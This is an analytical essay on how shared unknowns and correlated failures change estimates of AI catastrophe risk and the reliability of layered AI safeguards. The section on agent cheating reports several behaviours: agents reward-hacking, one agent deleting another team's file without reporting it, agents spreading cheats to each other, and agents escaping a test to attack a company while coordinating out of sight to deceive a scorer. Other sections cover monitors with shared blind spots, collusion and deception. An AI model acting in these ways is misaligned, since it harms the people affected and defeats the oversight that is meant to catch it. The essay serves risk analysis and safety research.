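An analyst can also predict the consequences of a fall in house prices correctly and still misjudge the risk of widespread default. Suppose the analyst knows that 10% of the loans in a large pool will default if national house prices fall, and 2% if they don't. If the analyst gives a fall a probability of 5% when the evidence supports 50%, they will also put the chance of more than 8% of the loans defaulting at 5% instead of 50%. Better loan data will not correct this, because the error is in the probability of a fall.

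Now suppose an investor buys senior tranches from ten such pools, and each tranche loses money only if more than 8% of the loans in its pool default. The analyst's own beliefs imply a 5% chance that all ten tranches lose money, since a fall in prices would hit every pool. Treating the pools as independent would instead give 5% to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. Even the 5% figure is ten times too low, because the analyst's credence in a fall was too low.

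## How a shared unknown such as alignment difficulty changes the probability of an AI risk chain

Alignment difficulty can affect several steps of an AI risk argument at once, as national house prices affected many mortgage securities at once. If alignment is very hard, developers are more likely to release dangerous systems, those systems are more likely to do serious damage, and people are more likely to fail when they try to correct them. Because nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, anyone who learned that one of these things had happened would have more reason to expect the others.

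### One unknown and three premises

Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, and you think the two are equally likely. Take a premise chain with three premises:

1. Developers would deploy an AI system with dangerous objectives.
2. A deployed system of this kind would do great damage.
3. People would fail to bring it back under control.

Each premise is a claim about what would happen if the occasion arose, so a later premise can be true even if an earlier one is false. Each has a probability of 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it is easy. The premises are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether alignment is hard or easy, learning that one premise is true doesn't change the probability of the others.

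Your credence in each premise on its own is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Multiplying three of these together gives 9%. But the probability that all three are true is 0.512 if alignment is hard and 0.001 if it is easy, so your credence in all three should be the average, about 26%.

The chain rule gives the same answer as long as you revise your view of alignment after each premise.

| What you suppose to be true | Credence that alignment is hard | Credence in the next premise | The same, for someone who updates only partly |
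|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Premise 1 | 89% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Premises 1 and 2 | 98% | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Product of the three credences | | 26% | 16% |

The person in the last column imagines that premise 1 is true, raises their credence in hard alignment only to 71%, and leaves it there. They use the right formula and multiply correctly, but their answer of 16% is wrong because they updated too little. Someone who updated too much, giving the second and third premises 0.95 each, would get 41%, which is further from the correct answer than 16%.

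Another way to get the right answer is to make the shared unknown a premise. "Alignment is hard" has a probability of 0.5. If it is true, each of the other three premises has a probability of 0.8, regardless of whether the others are true, so the product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 25.6%. This omits the 0.05 percentage points for the chance that all three premises are true even though alignment is easy.

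Alignment difficulty has such a large effect here because each premise is eight times as likely if alignment is hard. The next table keeps the credence in each premise at 0.45, so multiplying the unconditional figures always gives 9.1%.

| Probability of each premise if alignment is hard | If it is easy | Correct credence in all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 9.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 12.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 25.7% |
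| 0.9 | 0 | 36.5% |

In the first row, ignoring the shared unknown causes almost no error. So alignment difficulty has a large effect on the result only if it greatly changes the probabilities of several premises. The length of the chain matters too. With six premises, each at 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it is easy, multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 0.8%, while the correct credence is 13%.

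### What links the premises in practice

Real premises also affect each other directly. In Carlsmith's chain, strong incentives to build APS systems (premise 2) make deploying flawed ones more tempting (premise 3). Carlsmith's estimate of great damage (premise 4) is much higher if premises 2 and 3 are true, because people would then probably be building flawed systems that somebody wants to use. He expects the less responsible developers to go first, and the others to follow or be left behind.

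One failure can also lead to another, much as a supplier's bankruptcy can threaten a carmaker. A misaligned system might behave well for years because an early attempt to take power would probably fail. Carlsmith suggests that its incentives could change once other misaligned systems had disrupted society.

Premises can also be linked because they depend on the same unknown. Alignment difficulty affects premises 3, 4 and 5, because if developers have no solution that works for more capable systems, accidents may continue even as society watches them get worse. The speed of capability gains affects premises 4 and 5. Fast gains leave less time to learn from accidents and make a lead of a few months a larger advantage. The strength of incentives affects premises 2, 3 and 4. Learning that premise 2 is true would establish that the incentives are strong, but not how strong they are.

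In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that speed links premises 4 and 5 very tightly. He thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, because small improvements in thinking can greatly change what a system can do. Carlsmith replied sympathetically that he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to reflect a greater correlation between the two.

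### When accidents prompt correction

One premise can also make a later one less likely. After a serious accident, companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or agree on bans that would have been unthinkable before. Carlsmith cites nuclear power, which the United States and other countries cut back partly because of well-known accidents. If people respond to AI accidents in the same way, premise 4 makes premise 5 less likely.

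In the hard-or-easy example, suppose that great damage prompts a response that halves the probability of premise 3, to 0.4 if alignment is hard and 0.05 if it is easy. Your credence in premise 3, given the first two, falls from 0.79 to 0.39, and the answer falls from 26% to 13%. The response would have to cut the probability by almost two-thirds to bring the answer back to 9%, the figure you get by ignoring both the shared unknown and the response.

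Soares doubted that people would respond well. He described the coronavirus pandemic as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks, and predicted that it would not even lead to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. AI has far more money behind it than that research does. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to much smaller nuclear disasters, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If a rogue AI system tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people, he could imagine research bans, and countries threatening to bomb anyone who built a large enough computing cluster. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but he did not expect an accident of that size, because it would take a system powerful enough to kill 50 million people but too weak to kill everyone else.

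A disaster would also be evidence about how well people respond. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller accidents before a trillion-dollar one, so premise 4 can be true only if people failed to learn enough from them. A trillion-dollar disaster might lower the probability of premise 5 by making governments act, but also raise it by giving an observer reason to think that governments act badly. A forecaster has to weigh these effects without data on either.

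### Do shared unknowns dominate?

The analysis would be simpler if the premises of an AI risk argument were linked only by what people don't know. To check whether they are, one can take each pair of neighbouring premises and ask what would still link them if alignment difficulty and the other unknowns were known.

| Premises | Direct influence of the first on the second | Shared unknowns |
|---|---|---|
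| 1 and 2 | Companies can only have strong incentives to build what is feasible | Whether useful work requires planning and strategic awareness |
| 2 and 3 | Incentives make flawed systems look worth deploying | How fierce the competition is |
| 3 and 4 | Flawed systems that look attractive get used | Alignment difficulty, how cautious developers are |
| 4 and 5 | Damage weakens institutions, but also prompts correction | Alignment difficulty, speed of capability gains, quality of the response |
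| 5 and 6 | Premise 6 is a judgement about the event in premise 5 | What the AI systems would value |

Early in the chain, direct influence seems to account for most of the dependence between premises. These links are fairly easy to take into account because they are obvious from the wording. For example, a forecaster estimating the probability that flawed systems do great damage will naturally suppose that flawed systems exist. Between premises 4 and 5, the shared unknowns look more important, and a forecaster has to think of them unprompted. Shared unknowns may well account for most of the dependence that people miss, though probably not for most of the dependence in the whole chain.

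Carlsmith's replies to Soares partly support this. He could think of a few factors that might affect several premises at once, including a fast or concentrated take-off in AI capabilities and general incompetence in society's response. But he thought alignment difficulty was "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense" with when advanced AI arrives and how well society responds. The laws that determine how hard alignment is don't depend on who is in government. The best link he could suggest between these was whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk and is very pessimistic about it, "is right about stuff". If Yudkowsky were right about one premise, that would be a reason to trust him on the next. This dependence is purely between beliefs, since Yudkowsky's reliability as a forecaster doesn't make AI any more dangerous.

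### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should not estimate risks by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the reference site Arbital, sets out his case, starting with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 75%.

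Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* suggests that Silver's mistake was probably to give Trump only even odds at the fifth stage, even if he had already won the first four. It does not fault Silver for starting with a low number, since the result surprised many people.

A shared unknown can explain how both numbers might be reasonable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 10% chance Trump was a very strong candidate with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and that otherwise his chance at each stage was 45%. His overall chance at any one stage is then just under 50%, as Silver thought. But his chance of passing all six is 6%, rather than the 1.5% that comes from multiplying the six single-stage probabilities, and after four wins his chance of passing the other two is 59%. So 50% could have been a sensible estimate for each stage considered alone, yet too low for the later stages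 once he had won the earlier ones.

Arbital lists several reasons why such forecasts come out too low. People may use unconditional probabilities by mistake. Even if they know to use conditional ones, they find it hard to update as far on an imagined surprise as they would on a real one. They may overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can make the product arbitrarily low, and a motivated sceptic has a reason to add more. To give a six-stage chain a 90% probability, a forecaster must average 98.3% per stage, which can sound overconfident. Yudkowsky concludes that the method is "doomed" and says he has never used it.

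Applying this to Carlsmith, Soares argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each premise will end up near one half for each, which gives about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own figures for a three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he then made quick guesses for all six premises, he got 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he was making the same mistake. He added that survival can also be written as a chain, which would lower the probability of survival instead.

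Carlsmith anticipated some of this. He warns in his report that the result may be too sensitive to the number of premises. The three-premise version in the appendix also comes to about 5%, but that is weak reassurance because he deliberately tried to keep his answers consistent. He made a better argument in his reply to Soares, which is that some claims really do require several separate things to go a certain way. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery, get struck by lightning and be eaten by a shark, it is right to multiply the probabilities. Shortening an argument can hide how much it requires. When a hidden factor links the premises, he recommends making it a premise, as in the 25.6% calculation above. For example, a forecaster could estimate the probability that Trump is a really effective campaigner, then also account for the ways he might win if he isn't.

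Other participants in the dispute reply that the chain rule is true, whatever psychologists find. This refutes the claim that multiplying is itself a fallacy, but it does not address Yudkowsky's complaint about conditional probabilities, which is about the numbers people put into the formula.

Silver's forecast can't show how common the problem is. A forecaster who gives 2% to many events should see about one in 50 happen, and critics naturally remember the ones that do. To show that chains generally produce probabilities that are too low, someone would have to compare many such forecasts with the outcomes.

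Carlsmith's published figures aren't enough to tell whether he updated far enough from one premise to the next. His 65% for premise 4 may be much higher than his estimate would have been without supposing premises 2 and 3, or only a little higher. To judge this, we would also need his unconditional probability for each premise.

### Correlations between reviewers

About ten people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities for its six premises. One analyst converted these to log-odds and calculated the correlation across reviewers for each pair of premises. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. For example, reviewers who thought alignment would be hard also tended to think that AI systems would go on to disempower humanity. If the sign of each correlation were an independent coin toss, the chance of getting two or fewer negative ones would be only 0.4%.

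The analyst told readers to put almost no trust in this result. The 0.4% is wrong because the 15 correlations all come from the same six sets of answers, so they are not independent. A low probability of seeing the data if there is no link also doesn't mean that a link is likely. The analyst wondered whether the write-up would have included the calculation if it had given the opposite result.

The analyst's handling of the data raises another doubt. The analyst left out one reviewer and, because Soares had answered the three-premise version, spread his two figures of 95% evenly over premises 2 to 6. Soares therefore had at least 97% on all five. With so few reviewers, one person with very high answers everywhere could make several correlations positive.

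Even perfect data on the probabilities people give each premise would not show whether any one person's beliefs are dependent. Suppose Anna gives each of three premises a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives each 0.1, and neither would change their mind about one premise on learning that another is true. Across the two of them, the answers are perfectly correlated, but each of them treats the premises as independent. Now suppose ten reviewers all hold the hard-or-easy beliefs and give the premises probabilities of 0.45, 0.72 and 0.79. Their answers don't vary, so there is no correlation between reviewers to measure, yet each reviewer thinks the premises are strongly dependent.

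Correlations between people can come from what they have read or whom they know. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least worried about catastrophe. Such a difference could raise or lower a person's answer to every premise. Mood might similarly shift one person's answers from one time to another. Carlsmith writes that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

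The correlations do matter to an outsider who has to decide whom to believe. If you think either Anna or Ben is right but have no idea which, your credence in each premise is 0.5. Because the premises share this unknown, your credence in all three is the average of 0.729 and 0.001, which is 36.5%, rather than the 12.5% you would get by multiplying.

### Bates's 1.6%

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates reached a much lower figure by treating people's answers as if they were unrelated. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least partly expert. They answered a version of Carlsmith's questions that assumed advanced AI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline and left out deliberate misuse. Their average answers multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked directly for the probability that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe,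 the average was 23.2%. For the self-described experts, the two figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

These gaps could arise because people updated only partly when they answered step by step, or because the direct question covers routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out. The superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises showed a gap in the same direction, so the pattern is suggestive, but neither survey can distinguish between the two explanations.

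Bates argues that averages are misleading here and uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord developed to study why we see no alien civilisations. The method randomly picks one respondent's answer to each question, possibly from a different respondent each time, and multiplies the answers. After thousands of repetitions, more than half of the products were below 3%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponded to a probability of 1.6%. One very low answer makes a product tiny, and high answers to the other questions cannot offset it because no probability exceeds 100%.

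The 1.6% is a strange number to use as a credence. Suppose you think the risk of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.2% or 20%. Your credence should be the arithmetic mean, 10.1%, because that is how often you would expect a catastrophe in situations like this. The geometric mean is only 2%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds for combining different people's opinions, and it has done well in some tests. But most of Bates's products combine answers from several respondents, so they are not any one person's considered opinion.

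Critics focused on the random mixing, which is justified only if people's answers to different questions are unrelated. If you keep Anna's answers together and Ben's answers together, half of the products are 0.1% and half are 72.9%. If you mix their answers at random, seven out of eight products are below 10%, because a product stays high only if all three picks come from Anna. The mixing therefore creates many low-risk results that neither Anna nor Ben believes in. It lowers the plain average from 36.5% to 12.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds only from 4.9% to 3.2%, so the geometric mean shows little of the change.

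Carlsmith had noticed the same problem when he tried sampling from ranges of probabilities for his own premises. He wrote that the sampling failed to capture certain sorts of correlations.

Bates accepted that this was the strongest objection and thought the premises might well be correlated. For example, if researchers build advanced AI by copying human brains, alignment might be easy because the copies would have human values. But Bates didn't think the correlations were large enough to change the conclusion. The survey showed more correlations than chance would produce, mostly involving alignment, but merging some of the steps made little difference to the overall pattern. One commenter suggested checking directly by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. This raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 2.3%, and the plain average from about 9.6% to 17.3%. Bates called this an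 error of around 50% and didn't consider it decisive when opinions differ by factors of ten or more.

That reasonably supports the claim that many respondents think the risk is low, but it does little to justify using 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe, since the ordinary average of each respondent's own product is about ten times higher. The 9.6% is also puzzling. If the survey's averages are ordinary ones, mixing the answers at random should leave the average product at 18.7%, so something other than independence must have lowered it.

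### Asking for conditional forecasts

A more direct way to find out how dependent someone thinks two premises are is to ask for three numbers: the probability of the second premise overall, if the first is true, and if the first is false. These have to fit together. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, give the rule for a target event U and an earlier question Q:

P(U) = P(Q) × P(U | Q is true) + (1 − P(Q)) × P(U | Q is false)

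In the hard-or-easy example, your credence in premise 2 is 0.72 if premise 1 is true and 0.23 if it is false, and the weighted average of these is 0.45. To keep that average, someone who says 0.6 if premise 1 is true has to say 0.33 if it is false. If they find 0.33 too high, because a false premise 1 would convince them that alignment is easy, they have a reason to raise the 0.6. This check makes them think about both possibilities, though it can't prove that their update is large enough.

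Dai and colleagues used the rule to measure how informative a question is. They had eight language models propose questions whose answers might change people's minds about 293 events on a prediction market, then measured how far the market price moved when each answer became known. Even the best model only narrowly beat a comparison that used random timing. They also note that any conditional forecast can be checked only if its condition occurs, so they could not see how the market would have moved after a different answer. For example, if premise 3 turns out false, nobody will be able to check Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4.

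Recent expert surveys include some conditional questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years under two scenarios. If many of the risks were more severe in one scenario than in the other, whatever differs between the scenarios would be a shared unknown for those risks. Comparing the scenarios this way could reveal a shared unknown, but it wouldn't show how much learning about one risk should change a forecast of another.

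The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to studying the links between AI premises when it brought together people who were worried about AI risk and people who were sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the most informative questions for the worried group tended to concern alignment and alignment research, while those for the sceptics were more often about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux, meaning that learning about it would not have changed people's forecasts much.

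### After the capability premise

That finding affects what people should conclude now that Carlsmith's first premise is close to settled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which one quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave only 30%. In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems also now work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks. It is harder to observe whether they understand well enough what power over people would bring them, but few people would still give premise 1 a probability of only 65%.

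If premise 1 is certain and nothing else changes, Carlsmith's 2021 figures give a total probability of 7.9% instead of 5.1%. His other five figures already assume that premise 1 is true, so raising them just because it is true would count the same evidence twice. Premise 2 is also close to certain, since companies are competing to build and sell AI agents. If both premises are certain, the total is 9.9%. His later figure of more than 10% has no breakdown by premise, so nobody can update it in the same way.

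But people have also learned when premise 1 came true. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 covers every arrival date up to 2070, and he mentions that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. Soares would have given humanity much better odds if advanced AI came after 2070. Suppose the 40% is an average of 50% for an early arrival and 30% for a late one. An early arrival then raises the total from 9.9% to 12.4%. Fast progress is also some reason to expect less time for correction, which would raise the probability of premise 5.

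The proof is much weaker evidence about whether alignment is hard. Someone who had trusted the two quarters of experts equally should now give the more confident quarter a weight of about 73%, and probably more, because the proof came so long before 2040. Whether this makes alignment look harder depends on what those experts think about alignment. If they put the probability that alignment is hard at 60% and the others put it at 40%, that person's credence in hard alignment should rise from 50% to 55%, and the answer in the three-premise example should rise from 26% to 28%. If the confident experts are more optimistic about alignment than the others, the credence in hard alignment should fall by about as much.

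## AI safeguards in layers: shared technical flaws and shared assumptions

A deployed AI model runs millions of times, so people can count its mistakes, whereas a premise about AI turns out true or false only once. People can also count how often two models make the same mistake. This matters because developers increasingly use one model to check another. Like the two channels that protect a reactor, the models give extra protection only if they fail on different occasions.

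### Models that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model share all their weights, the numbers set during training, so a flaw in one copy is in every copy. Different models still have a lot in common, because companies train them with similar methods on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

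Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions. If one wrong option is especially plausible, two models with nothing in common may both choose it, just as separate programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Comparing the models' agreement with random choice can therefore overstate how much the models themselves share. But whatever its cause, agreement on wrong answers is a problem for anyone who relies on a second model to catch the first one's errors.

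Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each use a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interview the top quarter. With the real models' rankings, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

Voting can't correct errors that most of the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models gave the right answer to 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model got 90.5% right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 voters were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be wrong on only 0.4% of yes-or-no questions. A simple vote also counts weak and strong models equally, so shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall.

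All 15 models failed together on only 1.6% of the questions. This is the relevant figure for a safeguard in which any one model can raise the alarm. But such a safeguard also produces every model's false alarms, which somebody has to sort from the real ones.

Knowing how often pairs of models fail together isn't enough to work out how often a whole group does. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that estimates of group failure based on pairwise correlations were 2.5 to 8.3 times too low for open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. When the same science questions were multiple-choice, there were almost none that every model got wrong. Luck may explain part of the difference, since at least one of 67 models choosing from a few options is likely to guess correctly.

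### When a second model helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models that judged whether claims were true. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.3, a false claim has an 8.8% chance of being accepted by both. Independence would give 4%, and the covariance adds the other 4.8%.

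Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce how often both accepted a false claim. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A partner from another family can be less accurate, which cancels the benefit of its different errors.

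Correlation had a modest effect here partly because errors were common, so the models would often have been wrong together by chance. Suppose instead that each model accepts only 1% of false claims, and ρ is still 0.3. Both models then accept the same false claim 0.31% of the time, which is 31 times the rate for independent errors, and the covariance accounts for 97% of that joint rate. Safeguards against catastrophe are supposed to fail rarely, so dependence may matter much more for them than it did in these tests.

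Measuring shared errors normally requires the right answers, which a company often doesn't have for a model in use. Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without them by asking models about opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both accept both claims share an error. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check finds those six. It misses the other four because at least one model rejects the true claim and so doesn't contradict itself. The check will therefore find fewer of the models' shared errors as they become more consistent.

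### Counting how often agents cheat

AI agents sometimes cheat by getting a good score without doing the work properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents built on 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the tracker's results, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

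These rates are frequencies, like the failure rates of valves, and more testing can make them more precise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but the agent faced the same temptation in all five runs. New scenarios would add more information than further repeats, just as a lender learns more from extra years of data than from extra borrowers in the same year.

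The published averages don't show whether models cheat in the same scenarios. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated independently, both would cheat in about one of every 3,000 scenarios. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated only when Claude Fable 5.2 also did, both would cheat in one of every 125. Researchers could check which figure is closer to the truth by comparing the two models' results scenario by scenario.

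Agents can also influence each other directly, much as one firm's default can damage another firm. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. That gap might have other causes, but in separate experiments Vaid changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted. Most also copied one labelled as rejected, so catching the first cheat didn't stop it from spreading.

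Faisal describes a real incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Because the agents were sharing ideas, they should not be counted as 1,200 independent cases of cheating.

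Counts of cheating also depend on how it is detected. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to check other models' actions for cheating. The institute tested this monitor on examples that people had identified by hand, and warns that the monitor's counts are lower bounds. If the monitor shares blind spots with the models it checks, the cheating it misses won't be a random sample of all cheating. Testing it on known examples cannot reveal cheating that both the monitor and the people overlooked.

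### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Developers hope that several imperfect safeguards will be reliable together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on whether the safeguards fail together. Suppose there are ten safeguards, each fails with probability 0.1, and a catastrophe requires all ten to fail. The probability that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, because nine of the safeguards then add no protection.

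Even slight dependence between safeguards can remove most of the benefit of layering them. Suppose ten layers each have a 10% chance of failing, and a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all ten. Under the beta-factor model that nuclear engineers use for common-cause failures, the probability that all ten fail is then about 1 in 100, the same as for a single safeguard with a 1% chance of failure. That is 100 million times the probability if the layers failed independently.

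Dung and Mai examine seven techniques for making AI safe. Three of them train a model on feedback:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI does some or all of the rating, following written principles.
- In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn to do better than its supervisor.

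In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters an AI system's internal patterns associated with traits such as dishonesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AIs to solve, and a stronger AI then learns from the combined result.

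The table shows whether Dung and Mai judge each technique to be vulnerable to each of seven conditions. "Emergent misalignment" means training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. "Hard checking" means judging work is not much easier than doing it.

| Technique | Developers won't pay its cost | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Dangerous behaviour in new situations |
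|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

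The three feedback techniques are easy to adopt, but they share almost all their failure modes. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and two are also vulnerable to collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the techniques' common training process and to their reliance on the assumption that checking work is easier than doing it. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only definite weakness they share is dangerous behaviour in new situations. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice or that the two can be combined.

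Dung and Mai argue that a technique with unusual failure modes can be worth more than a more reliable one that duplicates existing safeguards. Suppose a developer already has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first has failed, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance.

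The verdicts are judgements, not measured failures, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. Some verdicts are also unclear. The table doesn't count deception or collusion as a problem for iterated amplification, but the accompanying text says that systems trained this way may be prone to both. Dung and Mai count any condition that gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques that share a vulnerability won't always fail together. Suppose some condition has a 20% probability, and each of ten techniques then fails with probability one half, independently of the others. Each technique still fails 10% of the time overall, but all ten fail together only about once in 5,000 times. The table contains no probabilities, so we can't use it to work out where the real figure lies between one in 10 billion, if the failures were independent, and one in ten, if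 they always coincided.

The seven conditions also differ in whether researchers can measure how often they occur. Researchers can train many models on insecure code and count how many start to behave badly in general, but they cannot count how often AI capabilities make an extreme jump over the next decade, because that decade will happen only once. If you think such a jump would defeat four of the seven techniques, your doubts about those four should rise and fall together, even if every test so far has shown them failing separately.

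### Survival stories as layers

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the idea of layers to humanity's survival as a whole. They use the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only if the holes line up. Their four slices are ways in which humanity might survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
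- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity.

Any one of these layers would be enough. Cappelen and colleagues say that our prospects depend on how reliable each layer is and whether the layers fail independently. They also give a separate reason to doubt each one. The money and talent going into AI make a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but each country wants the benefits of AI. Powerful AI may compete with people for resources or resist human control. Overseeing arbitrarily powerful systems would require arbitrarily reliable safeguards.

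These challenges are described as structurally independent, but the failures of the four layers can still be dependent. One fact can strengthen several challenges at once.

A lasting technical plateau is a claim about what science will make possible over the next few thousand years, the period Cappelen and colleagues consider. It will turn out true or false only once, so there is no record of civilisations from which to count how often a plateau failed in the same cases as oversight. The overlap between these layers is therefore largely a matter of belief, and depends on how much learning that one has failed should change your credence in the others. People can measure how often today's oversight misses bad behaviour, but those measurements come from systems much weaker than the ones in the story.

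An unknown that affects several layers can make some more likely to fail and others less likely to fail. Suppose there is no technical plateau, and alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, AI's goals are more likely to be dangerous and oversight is more likely to fail, but frightening accidents might make a ban more likely. The probabilities below are invented.

| Layer | Chance it fails if alignment is hard | Chance it fails if alignment is easy | Overall chance it fails |
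|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural plateau | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Alignment | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Oversight | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| All three | 40.5% | 8.1% | 24.3% |

Alignment and oversight are positively dependent, so both fail with probability 45%, not the 36% given by multiplying their overall failure probabilities. But the ban is more likely to work when the other two fail. These two effects almost cancel, so multiplying all three overall failure probabilities gives 25.2%, close to the correct 24.3%. Correcting only for the link between alignment and oversight would make the estimate worse.

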